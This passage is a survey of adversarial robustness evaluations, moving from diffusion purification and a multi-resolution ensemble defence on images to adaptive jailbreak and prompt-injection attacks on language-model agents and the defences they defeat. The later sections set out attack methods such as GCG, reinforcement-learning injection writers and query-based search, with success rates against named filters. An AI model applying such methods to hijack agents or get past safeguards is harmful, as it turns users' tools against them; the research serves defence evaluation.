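Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, computed the gradient through the full process using checkpointing, which stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else when needed. Others had used checkpointing before, but Kassis and colleagues found errors in every earlier implementation.

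One error came from rounding. The recomputation must use the same time t as the original step, but the two pieces of code stored t in different number formats, and the small differences accumulated. On a test image at t* = 0.1, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient itself. Another implementation denoised images in small steps but calculated gradients as if the steps had been larger. Kassis and colleagues also found that gradients averaged over 10 draws were still noisy and the noise kept falling until about 64 draws.

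The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The smaller classifier is WideResNet-28-10 and the larger one WideResNet-70-16.

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradients | Draws per gradient | Copies classified | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 20 | 1 | Smaller | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps | Shortened process | 20 | 1 | Smaller | 46.84% |
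| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 steps | Exact | 128 | 1 | Smaller | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 20 steps | Exact | 10 | 20, all must be right | Smaller | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 100 steps | Exact | 10 | 10, all must be right | Larger | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 100 steps | Exact | 10 | 10, majority vote | Larger | 39.45% |

When only one copy counts, exact gradients did no better than Lee and Kim's approximation. Kassis and colleagues ran only 10 attack steps, so a longer attack might have lowered their 48.05%. But *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a successor to DiffPure, measured a similar 45.83% on the larger classifier with another full-gradient attack. Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29% for that classifier, and Lee and Kim 51.13%.

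The later drops come largely from counting success differently. If a perturbation causes errors in 30% of purified copies, a test that classifies one copy will usually count the image as robust. But an attacker who can submit the perturbed image 20 times has a 99.9% chance of causing at least one error. A majority vote over ten copies would still give the right answer about 95% of the time if ties count as correct, or 85% if they count as errors.

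Kassis and colleagues consider the single-copy test invalid because one random draw is weak evidence of how often the defence fails. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had already argued that the test understates the risk when an attacker can resubmit an image. Requiring every copy to be classified correctly makes little difference on clean images, where accuracy was 89.06% under this rule and 91.02% with a majority vote. The purifier's ordinary mistakes therefore do not fully explain the drop to 17.19%.

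### Dividing up the original score

Three comparisons indicate how much incorrect gradients contributed to the measured robustness. In Lee and Kim's experiment, replacing adjoint gradients lowered accuracy by 27.5 points with the attack otherwise unchanged. Kassis and colleagues repeated a test from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), in which all 20 copies must be classified correctly, and got a result 25.4 points lower. Wang and colleagues had measured 36.91% accuracy under a standard attack, and Kassis and colleagues got 17.19%, although they also switched from PGD to AutoAttack.

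The effect of randomness is harder to isolate. Going from one copy to 20 lowered accuracy by about 17 points, from 48.05% to 30.86%, but the two attacks also used different numbers of steps and draws. Whether those 17 points count as false robustness depends on the threat model, because an attacker limited to one attempt does fail more often, while one who can retry gains a lot.

Randomness had also made the original attack less effective. Nie and colleagues tested a version of DiffPure whose denoising steps add no fresh noise, and its accuracy was 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the random version. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. Under Lee and Kim's better attack, the random version led by less than 8 points at t* = 0.1 and had no lead at t* = 0.2, so most of the original gap probably came from the first attack's weakness against the random version.

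For the smaller classifier, a rough division of the original 70.64 points is:

- 23 points from incorrect gradients, including noise from averaging over too few draws
- 17 points from classifying only one random copy
- 31 points that no attack in the table removed

The last figure is an upper limit on robustness, and the 17.19% for the larger classifier suggests that a longer attack would lower it. If the defender takes a majority vote, the best estimate of the accuracy left under attack is the 39.45% in the last row. An undefended network would have close to 0%, so purification probably moves the boundary of the vote for some images. Adversarial training moves the boundary more. Lee and Kim measured 66.01% under PGD for the best adversarially trained network of the smaller architecture.

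They also put DiffPure in front of adversarially trained classifiers. Nie and colleagues had reported that this combination improved robustness, but it reduced robustness when the attack used better gradients. One network's accuracy under attack fell from 69.03% without purification to 58.24% at t* = 0.1 and 52.97% at t* = 0.2. The purifier gave the attacker another network to exploit, which outweighed any protection it added.

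### Disagreements about what remains

Researchers disagree about where the remaining protection comes from. Nie and colleagues attribute it to the removal of perturbations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* points mainly to randomness, which keeps the purified image away from the directions the attacker prepared for. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) discusses the concern that this randomness masks gradients.

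Kassis and colleagues argue that purification fails in principle. An attacker who differentiates through the whole system can use the gradient to make the purifier itself produce an image that the classifier gets wrong, so the perturbation doesn't need to survive purification. They present this as a theorem, but the proof establishes only that the averaged gradient optimises the probability of an error over all random draws. It doesn't show that a perturbation within 8/255 can make this probability large, so the case for failure rests on the experiments.

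Lee and Kim found that voting over several purified copies of an image improved accuracy on clean images but not under attack, whereas Kassis and colleagues report a meaningful gain from voting. The findings are compatible because Lee and Kim compared voting with classifying a single copy, while Kassis and colleagues compared it with a test that counts one misclassified copy as a failure.

The dispute with Wang and colleagues is about the attack. They argue that averaging gradients over all purification runs weakens it, because vulnerable and resistant runs require different changes to the image. Their attack therefore concentrates on the vulnerable runs. Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients and reported no advantage over plain averaging. Against a majority vote, it fooled the classifier on three more images out of 256. When all ten purified copies had to be classified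 correctly, it lowered accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for plain averaging, a difference of 18 images. Kassis and colleagues dismiss this as noise, which is less convincing for 18 images than for three. Against GDMP, a related purifier that uses the original image to guide the denoising, the selective attack did clearly worse under a majority vote, leaving accuracy at 25.39%, compared with 16.8% for plain averaging.

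Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that nearly eliminates DiffPure's robustness, leaving about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with a majority vote over 128 copies. It adds smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise masks less easily than changes to individual pixels. The attack limits these changes by a measure of perceived similarity instead of a norm, so the result does not show that the margin at 8/255 is small. It also reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure to 0.78%.

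### Purifiers since DiffPure

MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, is a clearer case of masking. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide each denoising step. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software does not keep by default. The original evaluation therefore lacked a meaningful gradient and reported 92.67% accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives, and accuracy at 8/255 fell to 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 copies and to 2.73% when every copy had to be classified correctly.

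Some defenders have responded with new purifiers. *TARO* (2026) confirms that the smooth attack reduces the robust accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, and reports that its own method stays substantially more robust. Its method also resists adversarial examples made for a version of DiffPure, but this is weak evidence because examples designed for one defence often fail on another.

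Other new defences remain open to Lee and Kim's objections. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness and gives the attacker the random seed, so the attacker has no need to average gradients over random draws. But its white-box attack uses BPDA, which left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests, compared with 46.84% under their own attack. More BPDA steps do not help if the gradient points in the wrong direction. *NADD* (2026) increases the amount of noise and follows Lee and Kim's protocol with 20 draws per gradient, fewer than the 64 at which Kassis and colleagues saw the gradient stabilise.

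Better evaluations have also become more practical. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients with limited memory and controls for randomness when checking the finished examples. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its new purifier with exact gradients, 200 steps of PGD and 20 draws, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences. It still uses AutoAttack to compare the purifier with adversarial training, where an overestimate would favour the purifier.

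An attack can be weak even when its gradients are exact. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web-shop pages like those AI agents act on, and differentiates through every denoising step. Extending the attack to 180 steps lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15.0 for another, so the shorter attack had overestimated the robustness of at least the second. When the paper let each pixel value change by up to 128/255, the purifiers still had 30.0% and 35.0% accuracy on ten pages. Changes that large can turn any page uniformly grey, so unless guessing would score about as well, the attack still failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

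## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: a 2024 defence and its re-evaluation

DiffPure's claim to robustness rested on its accuracy under attack. The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) had additional evidence, because perturbations computed against it looked like real objects to people. The paper reported that, without adversarial training, the defence roughly matched the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and beat them on CIFAR-100. Other researchers soon reported cutting its accuracy to almost zero, but a bug had let their attack exceed the permitted perturbation size. After correction, its accuracy under their attack was 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

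### How the defence works

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which makes constant small movements and so sees many slightly different versions of an object. Their defence shrinks each 32 × 32 image to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, scales these versions back up, and stacks them with the original into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three. It also adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. A ResNet-152 network, already trained on ImageNet, then learns to classify the whole stack.

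The defence also takes predictions from the intermediate layers, using a separate linear classifier for each. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final prediction of a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, most of the intermediate classifiers lost little accuracy. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the last few layers. Attacks on early layers hardly affected late ones. But each attack targeted a single layer, so the experiment doesn't show how well the layers would resist an attack on many at once.

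If the defence simply averaged these predictions, one badly fooled layer could outweigh all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax to prevent this:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's highest logit.
2. From each class's values, subtract the highest value that any predictor now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors or, for intermediate layers, a value near the top, such as the third highest.

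Suppose an attacker has fooled one of three predictors into seeing a dog instead of a cat:

| Predictor | Logits for cat and dog | After both subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 and 3 | 0 and −2 |
| Second | 4 and 3 | 0 and −1 |
| Third, fooled | 2 and 20 | −18 and 0 |
| Combined | 3.7 and 8.7 (mean) | 0 and −1 (median) |

The mean gives "dog" and CrossMax gives "cat". Raising the third predictor's 20 to 200 would not change CrossMax's answer, so the attacker has to fool a second predictor.

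The rule also restricts the gradient. In this example, the combined result depends only on the second predictor's gap between cat and dog, so the gradient contains no information about how to fool the first. If a small step makes a different predictor the median, the gradient abruptly switches to that one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this "cat-and-mouse-like setup" as an advantage, but it is also a way to mask gradients.

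### The claimed accuracy

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" tested its defence against perturbations of up to 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. It also trained some models on FGSM examples for a few epochs.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, FGSM training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.44% | 46.88% | 25.00% | 37.50% |
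| With intermediate layers and CrossMax | 53.12% | 67.94% | 46.29% | 47.85% |
| Three such models combined | 71.88% | 78.13% | 48.16% | 51.28% |

The best earlier networks in the paper's comparison scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The table's CIFAR-10 figures all come from 128 images, so the 78.13% has a standard error of almost four points, about the same size as its lead over the earlier 73.71%.

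Their results also include lower figures for the three combined CIFAR-100 models without FGSM training. Accuracy was 40.63% after the first of AutoAttack's two attacks and 37.32% after the second, but the reported result is 48.16%. The final figure is probably higher because it comes from classifying the finished images again with fresh noise, and some images that had fooled the defence no longer did. As with DiffPure, an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly would benefit from the earlier successes. If those successes are counted, the defence no longer beats 42.67% without FGSM training, and its accuracy with FGSM training is 43.04%.

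### A spiky loss surface

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attributed the defence's apparent robustness to masking by its randomness and its way of combining predictions. One piece of evidence was a two-dimensional plot of the loss surface. To draw such a plot, an evaluator picks an image x and two directions u and v, often the direction of an attack and a random one, and computes the loss on a grid of points around the image:

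h(a, b) = L(θ, x + a·u + b·v, y)

Plotting h as a height gives a landscape, and a grid of 41 by 41 points takes 1,681 forward passes. The heights come from the loss itself, so they are correct even if the gradients are useless. An adversarially trained network's landscape usually slopes gently near an image, but the landscape for this defence was full of spikes.

A one-dimensional example shows why spikes hinder an attack. Suppose the loss at distance a along some direction is a + 0.5 · sin(20a). The loss rises by about 1 per unit of distance, but its slope, 1 + 10 · cos(20a), is negative at 47% of points. PGD follows the sign of the local slope, so it would move the wrong way at those points. Averaging the slope over one full ripple, a distance of about 0.31, gives exactly 1 and recovers the right direction.

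The plot covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, and a smooth surface does not rule out masking, since the tanh classifier's would be perfectly flat. If the defence is random, fresh noise at each grid point can make the surface look rough even when the average loss is smooth, so the evaluator needs to hold the noise fixed or average over it. Spikes are a reason to distrust a failed attack, but they don't prove that an adversarial example exists.

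Another existing check is a unit test for attacks. The evaluator modifies the defence so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the attack finds it. If the attack often misses the example, its failure against the original defence isn't evidence of robustness.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had themselves checked for accidental masking on a CIFAR-100 model trained with FGSM. They replaced the last step of CrossMax with an average and attacked the changed model. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they argued that accidental masking would have reduced robustness more severely. But the changed model still had its random noise and both subtractions, any of which could have misled the attack.

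A more informative test is to compute adversarial examples on a simplified model and then try them on the full defence. Keller Jordan did this for CrossMax alone in the code repository *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, using ten separately trained networks and no multi-resolution input. Running PGD directly on the CrossMax ensemble left it with 77.8% accuracy. An ordinary ensemble of the same ten networks had 78.4% accuracy on those images, so the attack had produced mostly harmless images. When Jordan ran PGD on the ordinary ensemble instead, the resulting images reduced its accuracy to 2.4% and the CrossMax ensemble's to 2.2%. CrossMax had added no measurable robustness to these networks.

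### The attack, its bug and the corrected result

Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack with standard techniques. Attackers usually use EOT against random noise and BPDA against a rule like CrossMax, with a plain average of the predictions as the smooth substitute. They also ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, refining the perturbation each time.

The first version of the paper reported accuracy near zero on both datasets. In December 2024, Stanislav Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, got different results, and found a bug in the original, which he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). Each round limited its perturbation to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three,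 and could reach 160/255 after twenty. Even half that change is easy to see, so the attack's success was weak evidence about the margin at 8/255. Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the first and senior authors, acknowledged the mistake within days.

The corrected version, from 2025, stays within the limit. Accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The 62% is lower than the 71.88% in the original paper, probably because the tested model was a weaker version of the defence.

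Fort had meanwhile run a properly limited attack on a stronger model that used all 54 layers. He measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 and called the robustness "non-trivial". The two results are compatible because the models and attacks differ, and both figures are upper limits. Both are well below the original 48%.

### Where the remaining robustness came from

The models in the corrected evaluation had no adversarial training, so the remaining 11% and 14% cannot come from it. CrossMax is also an unlikely source, given Jordan's result, although he did not test it on intermediate layers. Training on noisy, low-resolution copies of each image is a more likely source, since similar training had apparently made ME-Net's classifier slightly robust. An ordinary network would have close to 0% at this radius, so the boundary probably did move for some images. Some of the 11% and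 14% may also be images on which a better attack would succeed.

The figures claimed for the models with FGSM training, 78.13% and 51.28%, have been neither confirmed nor refuted, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan never released these models and Zhang and colleagues could not attack them. Adversarial training can produce real robustness, so these models may well be more robust than those Zhang's team tested. But FGSM training is the kind most prone to catastrophic overfitting, and thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all both ended up less robust than adversarial training alone. There is little reason to accept the two figures without testing the models against an adaptive attack.

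### Perturbations that people can recognise

Besides measuring accuracy, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which holds that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret. In one demonstration, they changed test images over 400 gradient steps to raise the score of another class. A pear gained an edge down the middle and became two apples, and a white cloud became a snowy mountain. Starting from a uniformly grey image, the same procedure produced recognisable pictures of the target classes, whereas on an ordinary network it produced something like noise.

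Earlier work gives good reasons to associate such pictures with robustness. It found that raising a class score in an adversarially trained network produces images resembling that class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same for randomized smoothing, which suggests that the effect comes from robustness itself rather than from one training method.

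Non-robust features may explain this. In the linear example, 100 of the gradient's 101 entries belong to weak features, so an attack looks like noise. Once the classifier drops them, the gradient points only along the strong feature. For photographs, the strong features are presumably closer to the shapes and colours people use, so an attacker has to alter something visible.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that the gradients of robust networks resemble the directions a diffusion model uses to make an image more probable. It attributes this to robustness against changes that lead away from natural images. It also distinguishes weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect the gradients' appearance and the model's accuracy differently, so a model with more recognisable gradients isn't always more robust.

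In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested whether models with recognisable gradients are robust, which doesn't follow from robust models having recognisable gradients. They trained classifiers to have such gradients and reported that the classifiers became significantly more robust. This supports the hypothesis for networks whose training changed the gradients, but it does not cover a defence that makes gradients look recognisable in some other way.

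Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments suggest that this is what happened here. Elsewhere in the paper, they attacked two kinds of undefended model, ImageNet classifiers and CLIP, which matches images with text. They built the perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions and added random noise and small shifts during the attack. For CLIP, a plain perturbation looked like noise. Adding random noise gave a hint of structure, adding shifts brought out the outlines of buildings, and adding the other resolutions produced a clear picture of Cambridge. The model stayed the same throughout, so its decision boundary could not have caused the improvement.

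The defence uses the same ingredients. Each pixel of the 4 × 4 copy corresponds to a block of about 8 × 8 pixels in the original, so the attacker's gradient contains broad, smooth patches as well as fine texture. Noise and shifts also weaken fine patterns that work only at one exact position. The resulting perturbation can look like an object even if a smaller, less recognisable perturbation would also fool the network.

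Another problem is that each pixel value in the pear and the cloud could change by up to 128/255, 16 times the radius at which Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robustness. These pictures show where one search ended, but the margin depends on the smallest perturbation that works. The corrected attack found perturbations within 8/255 for most images.

Fort interprets those successes differently in his reply. He argues that even properly limited attacks on a strong version of the defence often change what people see, so the network is not clearly wrong in those cases. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the network that a picture of a house showed a road, and the audience also took a picture of the sea for a mountain.

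He is right that a fixed radius can be too large for some images, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues had shown for handwritten digits. CIFAR-100 images are small and often ambiguous, so a few labels may well change at 8/255. But two images and a restricted choice of answers don't show how often this happens. Label changes could explain the fall from 48% to 14% only if people saw a different class in roughly a third of all test images. Adversarially trained networks keep over 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under strong attacks at the same radius, which makes that many label changes unlikely, at least for that dataset. A proper test would show people a random sample of the successfully attacked images, mixed with unaltered ones, and let them choose from all 100 classes.

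## Defences of language models: robustness without an agreed distance

Fort and his critics disagreed about what people see in an attacked image, but both sides limited the attack to 8/255. Researchers have no such limit for language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the smallest change is to add, delete or replace one token. But the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how small a change is, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning.

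Attackers usually have no reason to keep their changes to the text small. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to make the model produce content its developer tried to block. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the user's wishes. Either attack works if the model does the wrong thing, however odd the text looks. The threat model limits where attackers can write and perhaps how often they can try, but seldom how much they can change the text.

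A language model still has a boundary between the texts it handles safely and those it doesn't, but researchers have no agreed measure of distance between texts, so they have no agreed way to measure the margin. They instead report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its goal.

### Why gradients help less with text

A language model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. An attacker with access to the weights can use the gradient to compute which way to move that vector, but almost no point in that direction is the embedding of a real token. The attacker has to switch to a real token, whose embedding may be too far away for the gradient to predict the effect.

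Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call current gradient attacks on text unreliable. The best known, GCG, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, 256,000 in total, to optimise 20 tokens. By comparison, 20 steps of PGD are enough to defeat an undefended image network.

This makes a failed attack even harder to interpret on text than on images, because a gradient attack on text can fail even against an undefended model.

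### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Defenders had typically tested against fixed lists of known attacks, or generic automated attacks with a small budget.

For each defence, the team chose the attacks it expected to work best. One was GCG, another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, and a third had a language model revise its most promising attempts using up to 800 queries. The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

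Eight of the defences protect AI agents from prompt injection. The team tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks. The table compares a standard fixed attack with the search attack. The median query count covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries | Tasks completed without an attack |
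|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| with Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| with PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| with Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| with Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
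| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

Spotlighting marks untrusted material with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard are separate detectors that screen text for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to resist injections, and its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%.

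The other four defences did no better. RPO, a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks, failed against 98% of reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of GCG attacks. Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on known kinds of attack, failed against every reinforcement-learning attack. Data Sentinel checks whether a detector model can still repeat a secret key after reading the input. Its inventors had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr's team bypassed it every time.

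Fixed attacks can make any defence look good if the underlying model already resists them. GPT-5 Mini with no defence withstood the fixed attack in every scenario, but the search attack broke it in 75% of them. Training on fixed attacks has a similar weakness. Nasr and colleagues compare it to the training of the image networks that learnt to resist only the weak attacks they were trained on.

MELON's robustness partly depended on the attacker not knowing how the defence works. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker lacked this knowledge and 95% when the attacker had it.

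Nasr and colleagues write that the two prompting defences added no robustness, but Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 scenarios. They expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too. They also say that results vary a lot between runs, so it is hard to tell whether Spotlighting helped or the drop was due to chance.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Simple algorithms are far better than people at finding adversarial examples for images, so a defender can run a strong test without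 recruiting anyone, but this is not yet true for text.

### One prompt or a whole conversation

Most safety benchmarks use a single prompt, but real attackers can keep talking after a refusal. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 proprietary models, using 2,006 single prompts per model and a total of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the problem. They tested the models without the filters and system prompts that deployed products usually add.

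| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Across all 15 models, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found multi-turn rates two to ten times as high as single-turn ones.

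The results for Amazon's Nova models make it harder to attribute these differences to persistence. An attacker who has several turns can always stop after the first, so the best multi-turn attack cannot be weaker than the best single prompt with the same goal. Yet all three Nova models resisted the multi-turn attacks better than the single prompts. The two tests must therefore differ in more than the number of turns, probably in their prompts and topics, and these differences may also explain some of the increase for other models.

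Grok 4.1 Fast allows a cleaner comparison, because the tests stayed the same and only the reasoning setting changed. Turning reasoning on lowered multi-turn attack success by about 45 points but single-turn success by only 10. Testing only single prompts would have missed most of the difference. The multi-turn rates may also understate the risk, since they count individual attacks and a conversation contained almost five on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher.

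### Retraining on a larger pile of attacks

Developers can also collect successful injections and retrain the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection makes a better defence. Two tools that train a language model to write injections, RL-Hammer and *PISmith* (2026), were used to attack two small models on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer collected 4,282 successful injections and PISmith 7,132.

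He and colleagues then retrained each model on each collection, either with reinforcement learning or by having it imitate correct behaviour. They tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that had not appeared in training. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column is for the team's own tool.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
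|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The agents retrained on PISmith's larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. Even the difference of eight tasks could be due to chance in a sample of 40. On Llama, the collections were nearly the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 injections, so those two rows are weak evidence about the effect of size. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

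PIPETTE's collection was the largest for both models and gave the best result in all four rows, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. In the view of He and colleagues, variety matters more. RL-Hammer and PISmith tend to find a few strategies that work and reword them. PIPETTE has a language model describe how each injection works, and rewards the attacker for successes that earlier strategies do not explain. The team's measure of variety supports this explanation, but a language model does the grading, and Help Net Security notes that nobody has checked its grades against human judgement.

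The complete PIPETTE defence also includes a new retraining method. Automated searches with about 250 attempts per task hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks on each of three models. The searches adapted to the agent's responses, but they used a small model with 4 billion parameters to write the attacks, and their instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE.

On the undefended Llama 8B, the better search succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks, which left little room for a defence to show an effect. The evidence from GPT-OSS-20B is stronger, because hijacked tasks fell from 37 to 4. An attacker who knows the defence and uses a stronger model might still do much better. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, where Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks, a similar search succeeded against the undefended Llama 70B every time.

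### What could replace the margin

One possible substitute for a margin is the effort an attack takes. An evaluator can count the queries needed for a first success, or plot the success rate against the number of queries. Spotlighting did almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro by this measure, raising the median from 13 queries to 14. PIGuard raised it to 46 and stopped the search in 29% of scenarios, but the agent also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. *PISmith* reports success rates within one attempt and within ten, two points on such a curve.

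Nasr's competition also gives a measure of effort. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON, so the number of attempts per success rose from about 9 to 250. But in another scenario, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was added. A filter should not make an agent easier to hijack, so the participants' skill probably affected these rates, as did their habit of resubmitting shorter versions of attacks that had worked.

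Unlike a true margin, effort also depends on the attacker, so a better search lowers it even though the model has not changed. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs could break it in a day, and Athalye's team had similarly said that slowing an attack down does not make a model robust. This is right if the question is whether the weakness exists, but an operator who can limit queries and block suspicious users may still care a lot about the difference between 10 attempts and 10,000.

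Another option is to report the worst result over several families of attack that the defender did not train on, as He and colleagues did with their three attacks. An average can hide a serious weakness. In their tests of PromptGuard on Qwen3-4B, five fixed attacks succeeded 10.29% of the time on average, but two never succeeded and one, which an attacker would choose, succeeded 31.19% of the time. In Cisco's data, too, the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 points under each of five conversational strategies. The worst result still depends on which attacks are tested, and nobody can list every way to rephrase a request.

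Researchers have tried adversarial training in embedding space, moving the vectors directly instead of changing the words. Gradients work well there, and a norm and radius are easy to define. If a model's answer stayed the same for every movement within the radius, it would also stay the same for any text whose tokens all lie that close to the original ones. But most attacks add or rewrite whole sentences, which a small radius around each token does not cover. Many points inside the radius also correspond to no text, so the training may make a model less capable in order to protect it from inputs that nobody can type.

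Using a single embedding for a whole text avoids having to match tokens, but the distance between embeddings need not show whether two attacks work the same way. When RL-Hammer's attacker was rewarded for injections with distant embeddings, it earned the reward by changing capital letters and wording or adding irrelevant text, while keeping the same strategy. PIPETTE instead embeds descriptions of the strategies, which is closer to what a defender wants to know, although the distance then depends on how well a language model describes them.

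Some designs avoid the need for a distance. CaMeL has one model plan the agent's actions from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted material. An injection then cannot add steps to the plan, though it can still supply false information to existing steps. This guarantee is the closest counterpart to a certificate because it holds for any wording of the injection, but the design limits the agent to tasks it can plan in advance. Nasr and colleagues excluded such defences because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks succeeded 1.71% of the time against CaMeL, but the agent completed the user's task in 37.05% of attacked cases, compared with 44.48% without a defence.

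### Vassilev's argument about finite guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that developers cannot close every gap, however many rules and filters they add. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. In its announcement, NIST quotes him as saying that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

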